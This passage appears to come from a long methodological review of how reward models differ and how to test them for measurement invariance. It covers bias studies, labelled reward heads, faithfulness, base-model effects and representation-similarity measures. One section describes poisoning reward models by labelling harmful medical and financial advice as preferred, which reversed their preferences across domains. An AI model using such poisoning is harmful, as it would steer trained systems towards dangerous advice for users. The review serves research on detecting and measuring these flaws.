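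The models scored on very different scales, with average raw scores ranging from −30.4 to 16.6. Two releases of the same 27-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged −30.4 and −9.3. Christian and colleagues therefore compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of answer pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was positive for every pair of models, but some pairs agreed much more than others.

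The two models from one developer that put "Love" and "Freedom" first also differed at the bottom of their rankings. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness shaped the Gemma-based model more strongly, while training for helpfulness shaped the Llama-based model more strongly.

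Two models ranked the tokens more similarly if they shared a base model or a developer, had similar sizes, or were close together on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each factor predicted similarity on its own, but in a regression with all four, leaderboard position accounted for almost all of the explained variation. The best-fitting regression included leaderboard position (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), which together explained 80% of the variation in τ.

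Ten models are too few to separate these causes. Models close together on the leaderboard usually shared a base model and a size. For example, those ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th were all Gemma models with 27 billion parameters, and those ranked 10th, 11th and 12th were all Llama models with 8 billion. Christian and colleagues interpreted the small coefficient for base model as a sign that reward models inherit biases from pretraining. A 2026 study of words for agency and communion provides much stronger evidence for this.

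They also compared the models with people. On the website EloEverything, visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The data covered 12,515 visitors, 1.8 million choices and more than 7,000 topics. With a prompt that asked for the greatest thing, person or concept, the average τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two reward models ordered about 78% of topic pairs the same way, while a reward model and the visitors agreed on about 65%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

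The visitors saw pictures and were not a representative sample, so some of their disagreement with the models is unsurprising. The disagreement among the models is harder to dismiss because they all received identical text. In design A, however, the tokens take the role of persons and the prompt is the only item. A factor model can't be fitted to one item, so these rankings alone can't support even a configural test.

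### Reversing the question

Christian and colleagues also used prompts asking for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. Scores for "best" closely followed those for "greatest". For "worst", negative words scored higher than positive ones, as they should. But the two rankings were not exact opposites, because many tokens scored badly on both prompts and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recent coinage for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own.

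The two prompts work like the forward and reverse-keyed items of a questionnaire. As a rough model, write $v$ for how good a thing the token names, according to the reward model, and $s$ for how suitable the token is as an answer to either question:

$$r_{\text{best}} = s + v, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = s - v.$$

Half the difference between the scores gives $v$, and half their sum gives $s$. If a token scores −8 for "best" and −10 for "worst", then $v = 1$ and $s = -9$. The low score for "best" comes entirely from unsuitability, because the model rates the thing itself as slightly good.

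This matters for the study's most disturbing result, the low scores for some identity groups. The Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of any token for the greatest thing ever, lower than "jihadists". EloEverything visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked the term about 6,591st on average. With only one prompt, these results look like judgements that the groups are bad.

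Christian and colleagues ran an automatic search for short sequences that scored very low in the Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters. "Jews" appeared in the results for both the prompt about the greatest thing and the prompt about the worst thing. If the model treated the group as bad, naming it as the worst thing should have earned a high score. Low scores on both prompts suggest instead that the model penalizes any mention of the group, perhaps because such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data. The penalty is still harmful, since a policy trained on this model's scores would learn to avoid the subject.

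The rough model above assumes that both prompts are equally sensitive to $v$, but in most of the ten reward models the positive prompts separated good things from one another more sharply than bad things. For "worst", half the models showed the opposite pattern. The rough model also leaves out word frequency, which affected the scores. After allowing for whether a word was positive or negative, common words scored significantly higher in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

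The data could support a basic configural test for one concept, the goodness of a thing, using the reversed prompt and published ratings of how positive each word is. A proper test would need more prompts, and answers longer than one word. Testing loadings would also require a common unit, which is lost when scores are converted to rankings.

### Opinions and the scale problem

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven open reward models, all now old, to score the answer options to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. She turned each model's scores for a question into percentages with the softmax function, which gives an option with score $r$ a share proportional to $e^r$. She then measured how close these percentages were to the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. She also used PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models.

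How closely a reward model's opinions matched people's depended mostly on the model. For all PRISM respondents together, closeness ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. The ranking of groups by closeness varied less between models. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67, and the models tended to be closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. The rankings were very similar for income groups (0.91) but almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). Describing a respondent in the prompt did little to move a model's opinions towards those of that person's group.

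The softmax step makes the first of these results hard to interpret. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three ordered answers, a reward model with scores of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 reproduces the split exactly and gets a closeness of 1. A second model with every score five times larger gives the first answer 92%, and its closeness falls to 0.70, even though it ranks the answers the same way and the gaps between its scores are in the same proportions. Some of the range from 0.73 to 0.93 may therefore reflect only the size of each model's scores.

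Scale could also affect the ranking of groups. A reward model with tiny gaps between its scores spreads its percentages almost evenly, so it will be closest to whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. Several such models would agree on the ranking without sharing any opinions. Shuffling each model's scores among the answer options would test this, since any agreement that remains can't come from opinions.

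Several questions on the same subject, such as immigration, could serve as indicators of one attitude, and the order of the answers roughly gives each text's level on that attitude. With texts labeled by subject and level, the data could support a configural test, and also a metric test if someone first put the rewards on a common scale. Yang compares whole distributions of answers, which mixes attitudes on different subjects together.

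### Stereotypes and benchmark rank

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) avoids the scale problem by counting which of two texts scores higher. It tests 16 dedicated reward models and 11 chat models that were trained directly on preferences and so define a reward implicitly.

One of their datasets, StereoSet, continues a sentence such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" in either a stereotypical or an anti-stereotypical way. Another, WinoGender, has sentences about people's occupations that differ only in the pronoun. The table gives their results for five leading reward models, converted to percentages of pairs.

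| Reward model | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | All StereoSet pairs | Prefers "she" to "he" on WinoGender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% | 49% | 27% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% | 46% | 51% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% | 47% | 47% |
| InternLM2 7B | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% | 59% | 60% |
| Eurus 7B | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 45% | 65% |

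The first five columns of figures give the share of pairs in which the anti-stereotypical continuation scored higher. Skywork's near-neutral 49% overall combines a preference for gender stereotypes with a preference against religious ones. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the alternatives. Ghazaryan and Dönmez infer that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotyping but not stereotyping by gender or occupation.

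The items themselves could produce the same pattern. All five models do worse on gender than on race, and InternLM2 has the highest share in every StereoSet column. A single tendency to avoid stereotypes would fit these results if the gender pairs were harder, for example because their anti-stereotypical sentences read less naturally. The gap between gender and race would then come from the test rather than from the models' attitudes.

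ArmoRM has the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet but looks unbiased on WinoGender. The two scores measure different things, although Ghazaryan and Dönmez present them as conflicting diagnostics of the same bias. A reward model that always preferred "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers could score exactly 50% on WinoGender, because the opposite preferences cancel in the average. Using the two scores as indicators of one latent variable would therefore fail at the configural level.

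Small changes in wording or batch size can also change the results. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2's overall share on StereoSet fell from 59% to 45%, taking it from the highest of the five models to the lowest. The instruction also reduced how often it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotypical one, from 56% of pairs to 13%. They describe its behaviour without the instruction as avoiding stereotypes at the expense of context. Rescoring identical WinoGender pairs in batches of a different size reversed between 2% and 20% of the decisions.

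Across the 24 models with published RewardBench results, the benchmark score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics. The correlation was 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes, 0.52 with avoiding religious ones and −0.37 with avoiding gender ones, although the last was not statistically significant. The associations for race and religion disappeared within base-model families, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez consider the family a better predictor than the benchmark score. Christian and colleagues found the reverse for rankings of tokens. Neither study can settle which predicts better, because strong models come disproportionately from a few families.

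These data suit design B. An item response model could be used to find pairs that are unusually hard for one base-model family, but 16 dedicated reward models are too few for a reliable answer. Recording only which text scores higher also discards the size of the gaps, so the results don't measure how much a stereotype lowers the reward.

### ArmoRM's nineteen labelled scores

Each of ArmoRM's 19 objectives has its own output, called a head, with a name such as helpfulness, honesty or verbosity. An audit published as a forum post checked how often each head gave the answer people preferred a higher score than the one they rejected. A head passed if it did so in at least 65% of pairs, with a statistically significant gap in the right direction.

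Only the readability head passed on 800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, with 71%. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 heads passed, and according to the post, 18 passed on HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset with human ratings of each answer. The table shows the five heads that correspond to ratings in HelpSteer2. The last column uses pairs that differ by at least two points on the named rating, which runs from 0 to 4, and by at most one point on the others.

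| Head | Anthropic pairs | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, pairs differing on the named quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The contrast between one head and 18 is exaggerated. Four of the five heads in the middle column score below 65%, so the post must have used a looser standard there. On the Anthropic pairs, the honesty head reached 56.8%, significantly above 50% with 800 pairs, yet the post doesn't count it as valid.

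Overall preference is also a poor test of what a head measures. A good measure of verbosity should give long-winded answers high scores whether or not people like them. If annotators preferred the shorter answer in most of the Anthropic pairs, a perfect verbosity head would score below 50%. A similar problem affects helpfulness when annotators chose the less harmful answer, since the rejected one may have been more helpful. The verbosity head's 95% on targeted pairs is much better evidence that it measures verbosity. The complexity head's result is also much better evidence that it measures complexity, though it comes from only 35 pairs.

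The heads' scores are also hard to tell apart. Across 1,600 answers, the rank correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.86 between safety and honesty, although the internal directions behind the heads are nearly perpendicular. On the 200 pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, the safety and harmlessness heads did slightly better than the helpfulness head (71% against 67%). That gap could be chance, but the result is no evidence that the helpfulness head measures helpfulness in particular.

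The targeted pairs come closer than the other data to being texts with known levels of a concept. Scoring them with a second reward model that has labelled heads would allow a configural test, and also a metric test if the two models' scores were on a common scale. But HelpSteer2 has no honesty rating, so the stricter test did not cover ArmoRM's honesty head.

### Two ways to build a faithful answer

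Labels don't solve the problem if the labelled texts also differ in other ways. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models accurately report documents they disagree with. If an article makes a false medical claim, for example, a faithful summary reports the claim as the article makes it, while an unfaithful one might soften, correct or reverse it.

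The reward model from Tulu 3, an open family of language models, scored faithful and unfaithful answers built in two ways. In the first, both answers were written from fixed templates, which gave 1,880 pairs. The faithful answer scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% of pairs on safety topics, such as health misinformation. In the second, both answers were real outputs of language models. On safety topics, these faithful answers scored slightly lower on average than the unfaithful ones, by 0.07 points, or by 0.14 when the comparison stayed within one training step. Neither difference was statistically significant.

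Zahraei and colleagues explain that real unfaithful answers are often fluent, well-organised corrections, which the reward model rewards for their quality. If faithfulness adds 1.0 point and the correction's better writing adds 1.1, the faithful answer scores 0.1 lower even though the reward model rewards faithfulness. The researchers chose templates to keep fluency equal, but they also describe the unfaithful templates as cruder than real answers, so the 78.6% may include some reward for better writing.

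The templates are more useful for estimating a loading because they come closer to isolating the effect of faithfulness. The real outputs better predict what training would reinforce, because a policy that avoids a claim will usually do so with a fluent correction. Either set could support a metric test if several reward models scored it, but only one did here.

### Different values or different measurement

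A disagreement between two reward models about an answer doesn't show that they have different values. Suppose model A has a loading of 1.0 for honest reports about failed tasks and model B has a loading of 0.2. Model B may barely detect honesty, or it may detect honesty and hardly reward it. Both explanations predict the same scores on every text in that setting, so collecting more texts of the same kind won't show which is correct.

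The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If B does not detect that hiding a failure is dishonest, its developers need training examples that make the failure visible. If B detects the dishonesty but gives more weight to a reassuring tone, they need to change which answers the annotators prefer.

Disagreement can also come from how researchers ask the question, which is easier to check. An instruction placed before a text shouldn't change how much a reward model rewards morality. In one test by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, INF-ORM scored the morally acceptable action higher in only 39% of properly matched pairs, which makes it look as if it rewards wrongdoing. The prompt had asked whether an action was acceptable and then presented the action itself as the answer. When the prompt instead asked for a description of an acceptable action, the figure rose to 99.6%, so the original result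 was due to the format. If a disagreement remains after every reasonable rewording, the format is probably not the cause.

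## Reward models trained to differ in one respect

Released reward models differ in base model, data, size and training method at once, so their scores alone can't show why they disagree. Researchers who train the models themselves can change one of these and keep the rest fixed.

### The same data on different base models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues first tested ten released reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. They took words for agency ("success", "ability") and communion ("love", "family") from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Each model scored the words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

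For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If two normal distributions are that far apart, a random value from the higher one exceeds a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time.

Both differences reversed, so they can't come only from how suitable the words seem as answers. The differences for some other word lists didn't reverse. For example, Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both kinds of prompt.

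Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion, so size could have explained the result. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the base models, and found the same split in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave these words, even before instruction tuning. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model. If training on a reward $r$ turned model 1 into model 2, the formula for the optimal policy implies that

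$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the token's average probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1+p_2)\,(\log p_2 - \log p_1).$$

A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.44, while one that rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ scores almost zero. With Gemma as model 1 and Llama as model 2, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families.

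Christian and colleagues ruled out most of the remaining explanations by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On about 77,000 preference pairs from the developer Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then levelled off without closing. In separate runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap was smaller with more data, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The source of the data had little effect on the gap.

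The gap was more persistent in two other comparisons. A reward model trained from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its distance from the other two did not close after 100,000 pairs. Some released generalizable reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. But these models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

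The experiment shows that the choice of base model matters, but it doesn't separate the effects of pretraining data, size, vocabulary and instruction tuning. The results are also rankings, which give only relative positions, so they can't show whether Llama-based models overvalue agency or Gemma-based models undervalue it. A test for DIF needs an anchor for the same reason. Inherited differences in how models reward honesty are plausible but untested, because neither word list concerns honesty.

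### Reversed preferences

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, changed the preference data instead of the base model. They further trained two leading reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and its Qwen3-8B counterpart, on 1,000 pairs of answers from one domain, medical or financial. Each pair had one sound answer and one harmful answer, and the harmful one was labelled as better. In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. Both answers identify the likely cause, but the harmful one says that she usually doesn't need to see a doctor.

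They matched the answers for length and hedging. One language model wrote the training pairs and another wrote the 799 test pairs. As a control, they trained the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as better. The table shows results for the Llama-based model on test pairs from eight domains.

| | Before further training | Politeness control | Harmful medical pairs | Harmful financial pairs |
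|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer scores higher | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Average reward, harmful minus sound | −37.1 | −3.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Training on one domain also reversed the preference in the seven others. A standard benchmark would barely have shown this, as the overall RewardBench 2 score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training and 79.0 after the financial training, both still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. The models had learned to prefer plausible bad advice but not every kind of harm, since their safety scores stayed above 85 despite falling by 11.0 and 6.6 points respectively.

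Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially gave the harmful answer a higher probability per token in 24.8% of test pairs. Training it to imitate the harmful answers raised this to 54–56%, and direct preference optimization, which trains on both answers in each pair, raised it to 67–71%. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to reversal than language models. The comparison is suggestive, but the probability of an answer also depends on how predictable its wording is, so part of the difference may come from how preference was measured.

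The changes inside the reward models matter for interpreting a loading. After the harmful training, the angle between the final-token hidden states for sound and harmful answers shrank from 27.6° to about 3.5°. It also shrank to about 4° in the politeness control, so the shrinkage doesn't depend on harmful content. The reversal came from a much smaller change in the answers' angles to the reward direction. A hidden state gets a positive reward if its angle to that direction is below 90°. Before the training, the average sound answer was at 77.9° and the average harmful one at 92.8°. In the control, the sound answers remained closer by about 1.2°, but after the harmful training, the harmful answers were closer by 1.0° to 1.4°.

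The reward direction $w$ hardly moved, although training could have changed it freely. The loading $\lambda = w \cdot d$ changed sign because $d$, the change in hidden state, had moved relative to $w$. A researcher who compared only the reward directions of the original and reversed models would have found them practically identical.

The politeness control also shows why an invariance test must estimate the scale factor separately. Its average gap between harmful and sound advice was one-twelfth of the original model's, so on raw scores it would look far less sensitive to harm. But the spread of its rewards on RewardBench 2 had also shrunk, by a factor of three to six, so rescaling would explain much of the drop but probably not all of it. The control also differed in more than politeness, because the politer answers tended to be less specific. This may be why it sometimes preferred harmful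 advice.

Most of these results come from a single run of each kind, on two models from one developer. After 10 of the 63 training steps in one run, the compression was already well advanced but the preference had not reversed. The fact that compression came first doesn't show that the reversal depends on it. Puri and Prakash suggest testing whether it does by training a model with a constraint that keeps the original gaps.

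### Repairing one bias and gaining another

Developers often change a reward model to remove a known fault, such as a preference for long answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that this can produce a different fault in the policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from its score for every 100 tokens in the response. They ran each condition with four random seeds.

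| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained policy, so the penalty caused the shift in both. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers, since shorter answers might also leave out useful reasoning.

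Removing the reward for one feature can also change another feature of the policy's answers, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a starting policy's answers vary in length and confidence, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and with correlation $\rho$. The reward model adds 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy's average confidence is $0.5 + \rho$ higher than the starting policy's. If the developer removes the reward for length, the increase is 0.5. The increase therefore grows from 0.2 to 0.5 when longer answers tend to be less confident ($\rho = -0.3$), and shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5 when $\rho = 0.3$.

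The effect depends on the policy's own answers, and a fixed set of test texts may not resemble them. Lamparth and colleagues proved by constructing examples that a successful repair, a substitution and an overcorrection can all give identical results on fixed texts, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every text. They also proved that an evaluator can tell these outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the other suspect features in the policy's answers before and after the repair. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to certify a success in this way.

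They also retested two published fixes on five reward models. One adjusts scores for length after training. On a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and in three the correlation was stronger than before the adjustment. A pooled correlation is a poor target because it includes differences in reward between prompts, and the reward's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

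The other repair, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), removes a bias with a linear probe, and it still improved true quality with four of the five reward models. Three of the models in that paper share Skywork's second-generation training pipeline but have different base models, so they are useful for an invariance test.

Matching the answers in a test item for length can hide a new difference between reward models. Suppose a researcher repairs a model by adding a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, and an honest admission of ignorance takes 20 more tokens than a confident guess. The penalty lowers the reward for the admission by 0.8 points relative to the guess. If the researcher matches the two answers for length, both receive the same penalty, and the repaired model appears to favour admissions over guesses exactly as much as before. Length matching isolates the effect of honesty, but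 the researcher should also test answers of natural length, including some from a policy optimised against the repaired model.

### Planting a known difference

When an invariance test finds no difference between two reward models, there may be none, or the test may be too weak to detect one. Researchers can check the test by running it on models they trained to differ in a known way. They need to count how often it detects the difference they created and how often it reports one that doesn't exist.

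*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows why both counts matter. It tests whether language models treat combinations of identities differently from what each identity alone would predict. A common rule flags a combination if it lies further from the average than either identity does. Suppose a model attributes 3 extra points of anxiety to women and 4 extra points of depression to Muslims. If the two effects simply add up, a Muslim woman is 5 points from the average, so the rule flags the combination even though there is no interaction. In 150 synthetic datasets with no interactions, a standard version of the rule flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 combinations. Comparing each combination with the sum of the separate effects reduced this to 0.09. In tests with planted interactions, this comparison found 84% of them, while the common rule found 32% even with a better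 significance test.

Planted differences can also show when a method for choosing anchors fails. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested for DIF in how language models refuse harmful requests in ten languages. They simulated responses to 315 prompts, planted DIF in some of the prompts, and used their method to choose 40 anchors. The table shows how many of the chosen anchors had DIF, averaged over 300 simulations per condition.

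| Prompts with DIF | Random choice | Method, DIF in both directions | Method, DIF all in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 4% | 60% |

When half the prompts shifted in the same direction, the method did worse than chance. An invariance test for reward models could fail similarly if a base model changes the reward for honesty in most settings at once. In simulations based on the real data, the rule for flagging individual prompts caught only 32–40% of those with planted DIF and wrongly flagged about 11% of the rest. It missed so many partly because the typical planted shift was just below its threshold.

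Simulated data fit the assumptions of the model that generated them, so the tests also need a trial on real reward models. In the closest published work, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) took two copies of a reward model's scores and added random noise to both. Whenever a response had a chosen feature, they also added a fixed amount to one copy and subtracted it from the other. The features were an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. A language model then looked at the responses and scores and proposed features that might explain them. It often named the planted feature even when the noise was large, and did best when responses with and without the feature were both common. Each success rate comes from only ten trials. The experiment tested whether the language model could guess a feature, and did not count false alarms on models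 without a planted difference.

Christian and colleagues tested their weighted ratio by training Gemma 2 2B to answer with ten words for authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The ratio ranked all ten words highest, and of ten lists of moral words, only the one containing the trained words scored above zero. This was a good check for false alarms, but the trained change was extreme, so the test gives little evidence of how well the ratio detects small differences.

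For design A, the researcher could create the difference through the training labels. Suppose the honest answer is labelled as better in 80% of pairs in every setting. A reward model that fits these labels scores the honest answer higher than the other answer by an average of about $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ points. For a second model, the researcher lowers the share to 60% only in reports about failed tasks, which should reduce the gap there to about $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points. Repeating this with shares between 60% and 80% would show the smallest difference the test can reliably detect.

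The planted difference may spread to other settings. The effects of the medical training in Puri and Prakash's experiment spread to seven other domains, so changing the labels for failed tasks might also weaken the reward for honesty elsewhere. The training data should therefore include ordinary pairs from the other settings, and the researcher should measure the actual gaps on separate test pairs. Otherwise, correctly detecting a difference in another setting would count as a false alarm.

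To count false alarms, a researcher should train pairs of reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Exact copies of a model would give identical scores, so no test could tell them apart. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) did the equivalent for AI agents by comparing each agent with itself across seeds. With one common way of setting the seed, the success rates of attacks on the agents varied 1.7 times as much as predicted by a calculation that assumes independent cases. A test based on that calculation would report too many differences.

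With four settings and a 5% error rate in each, a test would flag about 19% of equivalent pairs at least once if the errors were independent. The researcher therefore needs a stricter threshold for each setting and enough pairs to check that it works. If 20 independent pairs produce no false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 pairs with no false alarm. Retrained models may also truly differ slightly, so a difference should count only if it exceeds the margin chosen in advance.

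Nobody appears to have published such a validation for reward models. Christian and colleagues have released the checkpoints from their training runs, so a first trial on words for agency and communion would require no new training. A working test should find a large difference between the early Llama and Gemma checkpoints and a smaller one later in training. Counting false alarms would require new runs from the same base model with different seeds.

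## Comparing hidden states with CCA, Procrustes and CKA

Two reward models may score the same honest answers differently because they represent honesty differently or because they reward it differently. Their hidden states contain evidence about which explanation is right, but researchers can't compare them entry by entry. The seventh entry of one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the seventh entry of the other's, and the two vectors may have different numbers of entries. Measures of representation similarity instead compare how the hidden states vary across a shared set of texts.

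### How the measures work

Let $X$ be a matrix of model A's hidden states, with a row for each text and a column for each entry of the hidden state, and let $Y$ be the corresponding matrix for model B. The researcher first subtracts each column's average, so that only differences between texts remain.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for a weighted sum of A's columns and a weighted sum of B's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the texts. It then searches for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has as many pairs as the narrower matrix has columns. If there are $p$ pairs with correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_p$, a common summary is the mean squared correlation:

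$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2.$$

CCA gives every direction equal weight, including those along which the hidden states barely vary. Two variants reduce the influence of these minor directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards them before running CCA, usually keeping enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but takes a weighted average of the correlations, $\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i / \sum_i \alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is larger when the $i$-th sum overlaps more with A's original columns.

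The orthogonal Procrustes distance comes from rotating A's hidden states until they lie as close as possible to B's. The researcher first divides each matrix by its overall size, so that its squared entries add up to 1. The squared distance is then

$$d^2 = \min_{R^\top R = I}\lVert Y - XR\rVert_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*.$$

The matrix $R$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The term $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of its singular values, which for a diagonal matrix are the absolute values of the diagonal entries. The squared distance is 0 if some $R$ makes the two sets of hidden states coincide, and 2 if no column of $X$ correlates with any column of $Y$. If one model's matrix has fewer columns, the researcher adds columns of zeros to it.

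Centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't match up directions at all. For each pair of texts, it uses the dot product of their hidden states in A as a measure of how alike they are there. It does the same in B and compares the two tables of dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. The usual linear form is

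$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

A value of 1 means the two tables are proportional, and 0 means no column of $X$ correlates with any column of $Y$. The table shows which changes to one model's hidden states affect each measure.

| Measure | Multiplying everything by 2 | Rotation | Stretching one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | No effect | No effect | No effect |
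| SVCCA | No effect | No effect | No effect if the first step keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | No effect | Can change the result | Can change the result |
| Procrustes | No effect | No effect | Changes the result |
| CKA | No effect | No effect | Changes the result |

Researchers call a similarity measure "invariant" to rotation when rotating the hidden states leaves the result unchanged. This property follows from the formula and holds for any data, whereas measurement invariance is a hypothesis about scores that data can refute. Two reward models can therefore fail a test of measurement invariance even when their hidden states are identical under a rotation-invariant measure.

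### Shared roots in factor analysis

Psychometricians met the same comparison problem decades earlier. When a questionnaire has several uncorrelated factors, its loadings form a matrix $\Lambda$, with a row for each item and a column for each factor. The covariances that the factors produce depend only on $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$. Rotating the loadings leaves this product unchanged:

$$(\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)^\top = \Lambda R R^\top \Lambda^\top = \Lambda\Lambda^\top.$$

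Two groups can therefore have different-looking loadings that fit the data equally well. Confirmatory models avoid the problem by fixing in advance which items reflect which factor. In exploratory work, researchers use a Procrustes rotation to turn one group's loadings towards the other's before comparing them. The psychologist Peter Schönemann published a general solution in *Psychometrika* in 1966, and researchers now use it on neural networks.

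After the rotation, they can compare a factor across groups with the congruence coefficient, which Cyril Burt introduced in 1948 and Ledyard Tucker made popular:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_{jA}\lambda_{jB}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_{jA}^2\;\sum_j \lambda_{jB}^2}}.$$

By convention, a Tucker's congruence coefficient of 0.95 or more means that two factors are practically the same, and 0.85 to 0.94 means that they are fairly similar. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is equivalent to this coefficient. CKA replaces the two sets of loadings with each model's table of dot products, written out as one long list.

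Like CKA, the coefficient can be high even when two models differ greatly on one item. In the earlier example with four settings, the loadings of A and B have a congruence of 0.94, close to the conventional standard for treating two factors as the same, although B hardly rewards honest reports about itself.

### An example with two features

Suppose texts differ in honesty, length and some irrelevant noise. The three features are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. Each reward model's hidden state has only two entries.

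| Case | A's hidden state | B's hidden state | Mean squared CCA | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, different rewards | honesty, length | honesty, length | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One shared feature, same reward | honesty, length | honesty, noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Honesty stretched in B | honesty, length | 10 × honesty, length | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Length dominates both | 10 × length, honesty | 10 × length, noise | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.02 |

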